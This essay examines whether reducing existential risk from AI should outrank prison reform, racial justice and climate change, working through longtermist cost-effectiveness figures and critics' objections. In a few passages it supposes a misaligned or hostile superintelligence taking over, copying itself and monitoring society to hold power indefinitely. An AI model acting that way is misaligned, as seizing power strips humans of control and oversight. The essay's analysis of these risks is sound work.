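# Should existential risk from AI come before prison reform, racial justice and climate change?

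## The charge and the terms of the comparison

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some philosophers, funders and career advisers hold that reducing such risks does more good than almost anything else a person could work on or fund, and most of them rank artificial intelligence (AI) first, above prison reform, racial justice and climate change. Critics think this ranking is wrong, and some think it shameful, because people are in prison, suffering discrimination and losing their homes to floods today, while AI has not caused an existential catastrophe and may never do so.

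The ranking developed within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Its members compare cause areas, which are broad problems such as climate change or AI risk, and ask which of them a donor or worker should choose. They began with poverty in poor countries and the treatment of farm animals. Much of the movement later turned to longtermism, which holds that making the distant future go better is one of the most important things people can do today. Strong longtermism goes further, holding that it is the most important thing and outweighs near-term effects.

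Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend the strong view in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of their paper separates a claim about value (far-future effects matter most to how good an action is) from a claim about duty (they matter most to what a person should do). The premise connecting the two is that when some actions have much better effects than all others, require comparatively little sacrifice from the agent and violate no serious moral constraint, the agent should perform one of them. A critic can therefore accept the claim about value but still dispute the claim about duty, for instance by arguing that neglecting people whom one's own society has wronged violates such a constraint.

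Longtermists usually rank AI first among existential risks because they think it is more likely than asteroids, climate change or nuclear war to end or cripple civilisation. They also expect an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, to remain influential for a very long time. According to Thornley, the effects of work on its development would therefore be unlikely to fade.

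### Where the charge comes from

The charge in its current form dates from July 2021, when the magazine Current Affairs published Émile Torres's *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*. Torres had once held the view under attack, and *Against longtermism*, an essay Torres wrote for the magazine Aeon later that year, mentions having published a book in defence of the general idea four years earlier. The Current Affairs essay opens with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype and a funder of research on existential risk, that climate change is not an existential risk unless there is runaway warming. It then attacks the odds that the philosopher Toby Ord gave in his book *The Precipice*, which were 1 in 1,000 for an existential catastrophe from climate change and 1 in 10 for one from AI. Torres's examples of neglected people are the victims of a warming climate and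 the global poor, and the essay does not discuss prisons.

Nathan Robinson introduced them in *Defective Altruism* (2022), published in the same magazine, which he runs. He fears that effective altruism will draw away people who might otherwise work on housing, "criminal punishment reform" or climate change. The philosopher Alice Crary put racial justice near the centre of *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), an article in Radical Philosophy. The three comparisons have somewhat different origins, so an answer to one need not answer the others.

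Effective altruists replied on their own forum. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* accuses Torres of misrepresenting the view and missing how much longtermists differ. A post about Robinson's essay, *Defective Altruism article in Current Affairs Magazine*, calls it a polemic but concedes that a movement that wants members in India or South America will have trouble telling people there that the floods and crop failures around them are less important. The critics' essays are polemical, and they mix at least five claims that need separate answers.

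### Five claims, and what would defeat them

One claim, a moral one, is that we owe more to people wronged or harmed now than to people who may exist later. Torres imagines two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that very slightly raises the chance that an enormous number of future people come to exist, and finds it appalling that anyone should have to toss a coin between them. Robinson appeals to special ties, such as a citizen's duty to restrain his own country. Dave Karpf, in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* (2022), would give people less weight the further in the future they live. Torres rejects Karpf's reason and holds that people deserve equal care whenever they live, but denies that bringing a new person into existence matters as much as saving one who is already here. An argument against discounting the future would therefore defeat Karpf's reason but not Torres's.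 Karri Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, makes the more careful argument that strong longtermism conflicts with a range of moral views that forbid or limit adding up different people's claims. To defeat that version, a longtermist would have to show that such views are mistaken. The whole claim also weakens if AI threatens people now alive, since both sides of the comparison then include present people.

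The critics also say that an AI catastrophe is too speculative to outrank harms that everyone can see. Robinson contrasts AI with the atomic bomb. Physicists who thought a bomb feasible could explain how to build one, whereas warnings about superintelligence seem to him closer to "prophecy or speculative fiction". This claim is mostly empirical. Evidence could refute it by showing first that developers can build systems with broad abilities, and then that such systems may act against their developers' wishes in ways that people cannot correct. Robinson and Karpf judged what AI could do in August and September 2022, when their examples were image generators, game-playing programs and convincing text, so their verdict needs to be checked against later systems. The second step does not follow from the first, and a very capable program that reliably stayed within its limits would be evidence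 for Robinson's view.

A different complaint concerns the method of ranking. Torres calls it an "abstract numbers game", and Robinson thinks that attaching probabilities to hunches only makes them look like science. Someone could believe that AI is very dangerous and still agree with this complaint. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which ranks AI at or near the top, partly agrees with it. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that different assumptions can greatly alter the result. It adds that the scores make some problems look 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, and that 80,000 Hours does not believe the real differences are that large. The complaint would be defeated if people using different assumptions, or a different method altogether, arrived at much the same ranking.

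Crary's main contribution is to argue that the method cannot account for injustice at all, because it adds up welfare from a standpoint outside history and so leaves out how one group came to be exposed to harm by another. More or better data would not answer this objection. A defender of the method needs either to work through a comparison in which a historical wrong changes the ranking, or to argue that injustice is bad because of the damage it does to people's lives, which the method can count.

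Finally, the critics say that giving priority to AI risk diverts money and attention. Torres points to billionaires who think about superintelligent machines while the climate warms, Robinson to young idealists lost to social movements, and Crary to a general turning away from current misery. *Remarks about longtermism*, written by an employee of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replies that Torres exaggerates the view's influence. Only evidence about what donors, workers and readers would otherwise have done can settle this. If donors would otherwise have spent their AI safety money on luxuries, prison reform has lost nothing. The claim also depends on the critics' other claims, because moving money from one cause to another is a fault only if the cause that loses it was the better use.

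### The formula behind the ranking

Effective altruists usually compare cause areas by three factors. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the approach around 2013 at the charity evaluator GiveWell, in a project that became the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, which 80,000 Hours adopted. Each factor is a ratio:

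| Factor | Units | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | good done ÷ % of the problem solved | How much good would come of solving a given share of the problem |
| Tractability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources | How much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or person) | How large a percentage increase one extra dollar or person amounts to |

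When someone multiplies the three, the percentages cancel and leave the quantity that a donor wants to know:

scale × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra dollar (or person)

Suppose, for example, that solving 1% of a disease would save 1,000 years of healthy life, that a 1% increase in spending would solve 0.1% of it, and that the world spends $100 million a year on it. An extra $1 million would then be a 1% increase, which would solve 0.1% of the problem and save 100 healthy years. If the world already spent $10 billion a year on the same disease, the extra $1 million would be a 0.01% increase and would save one healthy year.

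*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the effective altruists' forum, objects that the algebra is empty because the middle terms cancel, so one could as well put the number of dragons in Westeros there. That is correct as algebra, but 80,000 Hours splits the calculation into parts because it finds good done per dollar hard to estimate directly. The essay's more serious objection is that some problems yield almost no benefit until the last piece is in place, and making AI safe may be one of them, so "good done per 1% solved" has no obvious meaning. The framework handles this by using expected value, the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and summed, so that a 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as solving a tenth of it for certain. For AI, the result therefore depends heavily on probabilities that nobody can derive from a record of past cases.

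Of the factors, scale will often decide the ranking. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that causes can easily differ 300-fold in scale, while a hundredfold difference in tractability is a strong claim. Judgments of scale depend on values. In practice, 80,000 Hours takes scale to mean significance for future generations, and it tells readers with other values to substitute their own definition.

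Most of the critics' claims concern some part of this formula. The moral claim about present people and Crary's claim about injustice both dispute what counts as "good done". The charge of speculation applies to scale, which depends on the probability of catastrophe, and to tractability, because nobody can be sure that work on a danger not yet fully present will help. The complaint about method concerns the multiplication, since a tenfold error in each factor can produce a thousandfold error in the result. The formula takes other people's spending as given, so it does not cover the charge of diversion.

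### Three things that "prioritise" can mean

The formula measures marginal value, which is the good done by the next dollar or worker rather than the average good done so far. A donor deciding where to give $1,000 needs to know marginal value. A person choosing a career faces a somewhat different question, and a society dividing its whole budget faces a third. People in this dispute often say "prioritise" without saying which of these decisions they mean.

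Suppose the world spends $100 billion a year on one invented cause, standing for climate change, and $100 million on another, standing for AI safety. Suppose also that each doubling of spending buys about the same amount of progress within a cause (the pattern of diminishing returns that 80,000 Hours thinks most likely), and that a doubling does ten times as much good for climate as for AI. An extra dollar is a thousand times larger as a share of the AI budget, so even after allowing for that tenfold difference, it does about a hundred times as much good there. A donor should therefore give to AI safety. But a government that could divide the combined budget from scratch should split it so that the next dollar would do equal good in either cause. It would spend ten times as much on climate as on AI, or roughly $91 billion and $9 billion. "AI before climate change" is therefore right as advice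 to the donor, but it doesn't mean that society should spend more on AI than on climate.

Robinson quotes 80,000 Hours' estimate that the world already spends over $640 billion a year on climate change, and replies sarcastically that other people clearly have it under control. They don't, but 80,000 Hours' argument doesn't depend on the problem being under control. A cause can be short of money and still be a worse place for one more donation than a cause with almost no funding.

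For careers, the best choice also depends on who is choosing. 80,000 Hours gives extra points for personal fit, enough to make one problem up to 100 times better than another for a particular person. It also says that someone who finds a field totally demotivating will achieve almost nothing in it. A lawyer with 20 years of experience in prison litigation may do far more good by staying in that work, even if her donations would do more good in AI safety. *Against neglectedness* goes further and proposes comparing pairs of cause and person instead of causes, at least for direct work. But replaceability can be a reason not to do direct work. Robinson tells of a law student whose acquaintance advised against becoming a public defender, because somebody else would fill the post, and recommended earning a corporate salary and giving it away.

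Robinson's deeper objection to such advice is that it looks for the difference one person can make and overlooks what many people can do together. This objection fails against a single donor's reasoning, because the donor controls only her own money. It has more force against a movement that directs thousands of careers and billions of dollars, because the movement's choices use up the best opportunities and change how neglected each cause is. 80,000 Hours accepts the point for groups, advising that although one person can focus on only one or two areas, a large group working together should most likely spread out over several.

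## The calculation that puts future lives first

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of the world's people with a war that kills everyone. The first would be worse than anything in history, though David Thorstad adds in *High Risk, Low Reward* that the survivors would probably rebuild civilisation. Parfit judged the second many times worse still, because it would kill only slightly more people but would also prevent all the lives that would have followed.

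The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare should above all maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. He multiplied the number of future lives by the change in the probability that people get to live them. Since the number of future lives may be vast, even an extremely small cut in the risk of extinction has a very high expected value. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, 100 trillion people are still to come, so lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. This calculation depends on the total view, which holds that adding people with good lives makes the world better, other things equal.

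Whether anyone can buy such a reduction is a separate question. To show that far-future effects dominate, Greaves and MacAskill need at least one option whose expected benefits beyond roughly the next hundred years are much greater than the most good a donor can do sooner. Their near-term benchmark is bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough upper limit on near-term good, so they don't include prison reform or racial justice in the calculation. A cause that does less good per dollar than bednets would fall further short of the far-future option. They also leave out any effects bednets may have on later centuries.

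### How many lives are still to come

A typical mammal species lasts between half a million and six million years. If humanity lasts a million years, with ten billion people living in each century, 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) people are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill compare this with larger scenarios, in which humanity settles other planets or in which conscious computer programs exist and count morally as people do. They take the estimates from the researcher Newberry.

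| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The largest scenarios account for nearly all of the expected number of future lives. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the total, while a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives, whatever happens otherwise. On this basis, Greaves and MacAskill consider 10²⁴ a reasonable minimum and call it their main estimate. They accept that a reader may not want the whole argument to depend on speculative scenarios, so they repeat each calculation with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and with a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴,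 which assumes no chance of space settlement or digital minds.

### What $100 buys

Asteroid impacts are the best-measured case. By 2012 NASA had spent $71 million on its Spaceguard Survey and had tracked over 99% of the sky for asteroids at least 10 kilometres across. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact of that size would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that early warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. For pandemics, they put the risk of extinction at 1 in 22,000 over a century and use a published estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that risk by at least 1%.

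They have no comparable data for AI. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction within the century, and cite surveys in which experts give much higher figures. They then estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The $1 billion therefore has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. There are ten million hundreds in $1 billion, so each $100 has a one in a trillion chance. They multiply that chance by the number of future lives.

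| $100 spent on | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 lives | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Spaceguard, in the past | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the main estimate, every option beats bednets by so much that even large errors would hardly matter. On the restricted estimate, AI is the only option still open that beats them. Its lead is 4,000-fold, but it has the least evidence behind it. A reader who doubts that humanity will ever settle space therefore has to rely on two guesses, that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and that a billion dollars would remove 1% of that chance. Greaves and MacAskill list cost-effectiveness numbers of this kind among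 the weakest points of their case. They calculate that with 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe and a billion dollars that removes only 0.001% of that chance, $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than it would save if spent on bednets. They call that combination unreasonable, though they admit that others dispute this.

The result also depends on AI safety being short of money. When they wrote, only one major foundation made it a key focus, spending under $30 million a year. They aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on such work.

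### Thorstad's limit on the gain

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts the total view and expected value but disputes the result of the calculation. People who want to reduce existential risk usually think it is high. Ord puts it at one in six by 2100, and the median estimate at a 2008 Oxford conference was a 19% chance of extinction. If each later century is about as dangerous as this one, humanity can expect to survive only a few more centuries, so saving it now preserves much less than the table of scenarios suggests.

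The derivation, which starts from a model of Ord's, is short. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life, and let *r* be the probability of extinction in any given century. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

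With *r* at 20%, that is 4*v*, or four centuries' worth. Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

If *f* is 10%, this century's risk falls from 20% to 18% and the future's value rises from 4*v* to 4.1*v*, a gain of a tenth of a century's value. Removing this century's risk altogether would add one century's value.

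The risk *r* cancels out because, when it is higher, a proportional cut removes more risk but the expected future is shorter by the same factor. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher, so a cut of 0.1 points is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%. Thorstad also tries assumptions more favourable to longtermists. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, the 10% cut gains 0.5*v*. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut gains 4.5*v*. If the cut applies to every future century as well as this one, it gains five ninths of *v*.

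These results refute the claim that any reduction in risk has astronomical value. But reducing risk could still be a good use of money, because *v* is itself enormous. With ten billion lives per century, as in the Earth-only scenario, a tenth of *v* is a billion lives. Saving that many at bednet prices would cost $4 trillion, so a 10% cut in this century's risk would be the better purchase at any lower price. Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk could be quite valuable at present levels of spending.

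### The time of perils

Longtermists can escape the limit if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a species has acquired the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. Suppose that risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries, counting this one, and then drops permanently to a much lower level. A cut in this century's risk now also raises the chance of reaching the safe period, and Thorstad gives the gain as

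*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × (value of the safe future)

The first term can never exceed *v*. The second can be very large. At a risk of 0.01% per century the safe future is worth 9,999*v*, by the same formula that gave 4*v* at 20%. If the danger ends with this century, the 10% cut gains 0.1 × 0.2 × 9,999*v*, or about 200 centuries' value instead of a tenth of one. The gain shrinks quickly when the perils last longer or the later risk is higher (the first column below applies his formula, and the others are his own figures):

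| Later risk per century | Perils last 1 century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

A person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long and happy life if she survives, should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted all year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and might do better to enjoy the time she had.

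Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate implies that existential risk will fall, though they don't present it that way. Humanity can expect to last 10,000 more centuries only if the risk averages about 0.01% in each. Anyone who thinks this century's risk is 20% and still uses their figure of 10¹⁴ future lives is assuming that this period of high risk will end soon.

Justifying that assumption requires a reason to expect risk to fall about two-thousandfold within a few centuries. Thorstad examines three. The first is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord hopes it will become more patient and more united, but several nations already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so Thorstad calculates that uniting them would give each at most twenty times more reason to prevent extinction. The second comes from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that richer societies will care less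 about extra consumption and more about safety, and will eventually spend enough to push risk towards zero. However, his model assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, and it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry longtermists most come from technology. The third is space settlement, which protects well against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 this century, and settling Mars would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

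Thorstad leaves out a fourth argument, the most relevant one here. A well-controlled superintelligence might itself end the perils by managing every later danger. Greaves and MacAskill think that such a system, once in power, could stay there for as long as civilisation lasts, because it could copy itself and monitor all of society. If they are right, work on AI decides which of several very long futures we get, and one of those could be a lasting dictatorship. But the evidence for this is an argument about what software could do, since no institution has ever held power for even a hundredth of the time required.

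A forum reply to Thorstad, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, appeals instead to uncertainty. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly sure either that humans will survive for a billion years or that they won't. This is a good reply, as the table shows. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that the risk will immediately fall to 0.01%, and otherwise expects it to stay constant, should value the 10% cut at about 2*v*, twenty times Thorstad's figure. So a critic must be very confident that the fall won't happen, and Thorstad's objections to the arguments for it don't by themselves justify that confidence.

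### Lives that might never begin

The calculation counts a life that never begins as a loss, which Torres and many others deny. Southan (2022), summarising a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, calls it controversial whether adding good lives is good in itself. Many people think that bringing a happy person into existence makes the world neither better nor worse, which philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. One reason for it is a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is not worse for anyone, so the 10¹⁴ lives no longer count in the calculation.

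The intuition that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse is hard to state consistently. A couple might have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. If adding the child leaves the world just as good as it was in either case, the two outcomes with her must be equally good, yet one is plainly better for her. A defender can answer that outcomes with different populations are incomparable, not equally good. But large climate policies also change who is born, so on that view we couldn't say that a livable climate in 2300 is better than a ruined one.

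Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may depend on the total view or something close to it, but they argue that the case for reducing risks from AI is different. In the futures they fear, a misaligned system or a dictator's successor rules an enormous population, and what we do now affects how well that population lives but hardly changes its size. Most person-affecting views would give weight to that effect, and so would someone who thinks that civilisation does more harm than good, because a long-lasting civilisation exists either way.

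The reply covers fewer cases than they suggest. Much of the population they have in mind would be AI systems, and if those systems feel nothing, a takeover that kills everyone is extinction. Someone with a person-affecting view can accept the argument for preventing permanent tyranny over people, or cruelty to conscious machines. But if a takeover would leave no conscious beings, that person would count only the people who would die in it or suffer from it.

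### Very small chances of very large gains

Critics suspect that longtermism is a respectable version of what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, an unarmed stranger promises you more happiness than the world has ever contained if you hand over your wallet. You don't believe him, but if you give his promise any probability at all, he can name a reward large enough to make paying the better bet. Greaves and MacAskill offer a less fanciful case, a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die.

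They count this among the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. To defend the argument, they cite work by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas on a series of gambles. The first guarantees a good result, and each later one offers a far better prize at a very slightly lower probability. Anyone who accepts every step ends up taking the one-in-a-trillion bet. Avoiding that bet means stopping at some step and holding that no prize, however large, could make up for a tiny loss of probability there. Both positions are hard to accept, and the puzzle doesn't settle which to reject.

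The probabilities in the AI calculation are also much less extreme than the mugger's. People wear helmets because cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, so a government that acts on those odds is not being fanatical. The case is weaker for a single donor, whose gift of $10,000 would have about one chance in ten billion of making the difference. Greaves and MacAskill admit that few everyday decisions depend on so small a probability.

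Anyone who uses the main estimate of the size of the future relies on a small chance of settling space as well as a small chance of success. The restricted estimate doesn't depend on settling space, but it assumes that risk falls.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Greaves and MacAskill imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages. He would have overlooked the value of starting the scientific revolution sooner and might have spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. Our own efforts may look just as misguided a thousand years from now. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the argument needs only a reasonable estimate based on present information, and that AI safety work seems more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous. If no project looked promising today, a society could still fund research into better ones or invest the money for later. To defeat the argument this way, a critic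 would have to be nearly certain that no promising project exists or ever will.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney examines how unpredictable the future can be before the argument fails. He points out that an action matters in the far future only if it makes a good state more likely, that state lasts, and the bad state it replaces would also have lasted. Political forecasts lose much of their accuracy within a few years, and almost nobody has ever predicted the effects of an action over centuries. He therefore includes a yearly chance that some event will cancel the difference an action made. For example, a later catastrophe might wipe out the civilisation that the action saved, or another intelligent species might have evolved if humans had died out.

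Tarsney compares $1 million for public health, which buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, with $1 million for reducing existential risk. He counts only the benefits that arrive more than 1,000 years from now, and assumes that the existential-risk grant raises the chance of surviving until then by just 2 in 100 trillion. That is half a million times less than Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures would imply for the same money. According to the published text of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, in the version of his model where humanity eventually settles space, the existential-risk grant is better if the chance of a cancelling event is below about 0.0135% a year, or roughly 1.3% a century. Thorstad's constant 20% a century is far above that, but the fall in risk that Tarsney needs is much smaller than a fall to 0.01%, and it can take a thousand years to arrive.

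He finds that expected value favours longtermism fairly robustly if one is willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, but that on some plausible views of the world the argument works only because of those probabilities. Unpredictability therefore weakens the case for longtermism most when combined with a refusal to act on such small chances. On its own, it acts like a discount on distant benefits, which can be large enough to favour longtermism even after the discount.

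### Giving nearer generations more weight

Discounting welfare just because it lies in the future, which economists call pure time preference, would weaken the argument more. Greaves and MacAskill say that even a modest positive rate would defeat it. At 1.5% a year, a rate the economist William Nordhaus has used for climate policy, a person's welfare counts for about 1/1,710 as much after 500 years and about 1/3,000,000 as much after 1,000. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting because they think people's suffering matters no less if they are born later.

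Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, defends a limited version of discounting future lives (δ is the economists' symbol for the rate). A man may care more about his wife than about a stranger without thinking that the stranger has a lower moral status. In the same way, Mogensen argues, people may care more about their children than their grandchildren, and less about each generation after that. One objection is that most future people will be strangers' descendants. He answers that present humanity acts as a whole in decisions such as climate policy, and everyone in the future will descend from it.

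This gives Karpf, who would discount people by their distance in time, a better reason to do so than time alone, but it doesn't support a discount that keeps growing. In an earlier draft, Mogensen argues that we should value our distant descendants, relative to ourselves, at least as much as living strangers, so their weight should plausibly never fall below 1/500. If every future life in the restricted estimate counted for 1/500, $100 spent on AI would still do as much good as saving 0.2 lives, eight times the bednet figure. Pandemic spending, which already did slightly less good than bednets, would do hundreds of times less.

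### What remains with fewer premises

A reader can reject each premise separately and still accept Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that spending $1 billion lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000.

| Premises kept | Lives per $100 spent on AI |
|---|---|
| Total view, with some chance of settling space | 1 trillion |
| Total view, Earth only, risk soon falls to about 0.01% a century | 100 |
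| The same, with future lives weighted at 1/500 | 0.2 |
| Total view, Earth only, risk stays at 20% a century | 0.05 |
| Bednets, for comparison | 0.025 |

The fourth figure combines Thorstad's model with their spending assumption. If risk never falls, surviving this century is worth 5*v*, or 50 billion lives, and 1/100,000 of that is 500,000 lives for $1 billion, or 0.05 lives per $100. Strong longtermism fails here because only 0.04 of those 0.05 lives belong to later centuries, which is not "many times" what bednets achieve. AI work still saves about twice as many lives as bednets, but nobody knows the spending assumption to within a factor of two, so this figure can't settle which should come first. If $1 billion did ten times less than they assume, bednets would save far more lives. If an AI catastrophe were ten times likelier than their 0.1%, as some of the experts they cite believe,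 and money removed the same share of the risk, AI work would save about twenty times as many lives as bednets.

If the risk does not fall, the ranking depends much less on how many people might live in the Milky Way and much more on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much money can do to prevent one. Someone who also rejects the total view and doubts that machines will be conscious would count little beyond the people now alive and those who will be born anyway. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to be worth doing for the sake of people alive today.

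## AI risk counted in lives of people now alive

In *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2022) complained that effective altruists were making a simple warning hard to accept. They first asked listeners to care as much about people in the year 30,000 as about people today, and only later got to AI. Alexander wrote that if powerful AI arrives within a few decades and nobody can control it, it might kill "you and everyone you know". He relied on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave a 10% chance of AI that transforms the world by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

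If he is right, AI threatens prisoners, victims of discrimination and people in flooded towns along with everyone else, so even someone who gives no weight to future generations could put AI risk first. Whether that is the right priority depends on how much it costs to save a life by reducing this risk.

### What a life costs

The following example is illustrative, and nobody has measured its inputs. The world has 8.2 billion people, the chance that AI kills them all is 10%, and an extra $1 billion removes a thousandth of that chance, which lowers it to 9.99%. The expected number of deaths averted is

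8.2 billion × 0.1 × 0.001 = 820,000

at a cost of about $1,200 each. 80,000 Hours, citing GiveWell, says that saving a child's life costs roughly $3,000, so AI safety would be the better buy. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 and the proportional cut stays the same, the $1 billion averts only 820 deaths, at about $1.2 million each, and the child health charity does 400 times as much good.

The share of the risk that the money removes matters just as much. If the risk is still 10% but $1 billion removes a millionth of it instead of a thousandth, the cost is also $1.2 million per life.

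| Risk of extinction | $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | Removes 0.1% | Removes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $120 per life | $1,200 | $12,000 |
| 1% | $1,200 | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| 0.1% | $12,000 | $120,000 | $1.2 million |
| 0.01% | $120,000 | $1.2 million | $12 million |

To match bednets, which save a life for $3,000, $1 billion spent on AI risk has to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.004 percentage points. That means removing one part in 2,500 of the risk if the risk is 10%, or 4% of it if the risk is 0.1%. Greaves and MacAskill guess that the risk is 0.1% and that $1 billion would remove 1% of it. Counting only people now alive, this comes to $12,000 per life saved, four times the figure for bednets. The same two guesses put AI far ahead of bednets when 100 trillion future people are counted.

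In a similar calculation, Alexander valued a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse at 7,000 lives, which would cost $30 million to save through GiveWell's charities. He thought $30 million spent on existential risk could probably do much better than that. Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, replied that this isn't obvious. Spending $30 million for a one-in-a-million chance is the same rate as spending $3 billion for a 0.01% chance, and one proposed fund hoped to achieve the latter for between $100 million and $1 billion. At the upper figure the gap is threefold, which is well within the error of such estimates.

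Lifland's own estimate favours work on AI risk. He assumes that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would lower a 10% risk by 0.1 percentage points, which comes to $375 per life saved, against $4,500 for GiveWell's charities. He still calls the two approximately equal, because he doesn't trust such estimates to within a factor of ten, or perhaps a hundred. The estimate for animal welfare work was about $450 for the equivalent of one human life, close to the figure for AI. He concludes that ranking existential risk far above other causes may require caring about future people.

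Two comments under his post weaken the case further. One commenter, who had written about the question in 80,000 Hours' newsletter, expected the world to spend at least tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the next few decades, and guessed that additional donations would then do 10 to 100 times less good than the first billion. Another pointed out that people now alive will gradually die of other causes over the century. Suppose the 10% risk is equally likely to strike in any of the next hundred years, and the average living person has about 40 years left. On average, only about 40% of today's people would still be alive when a catastrophe struck, which raises the cost per present life from $1,200 to about $3,000, the same as for the child. The present-lives argument is therefore much stronger for someone who expects the danger within a decade or two.

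### The test that governments use

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024), Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley try to avoid the comparison with charities by using the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% for full-scale nuclear war, and get a 17% risk of a global catastrophe over the next century, or 1.85% over the next decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

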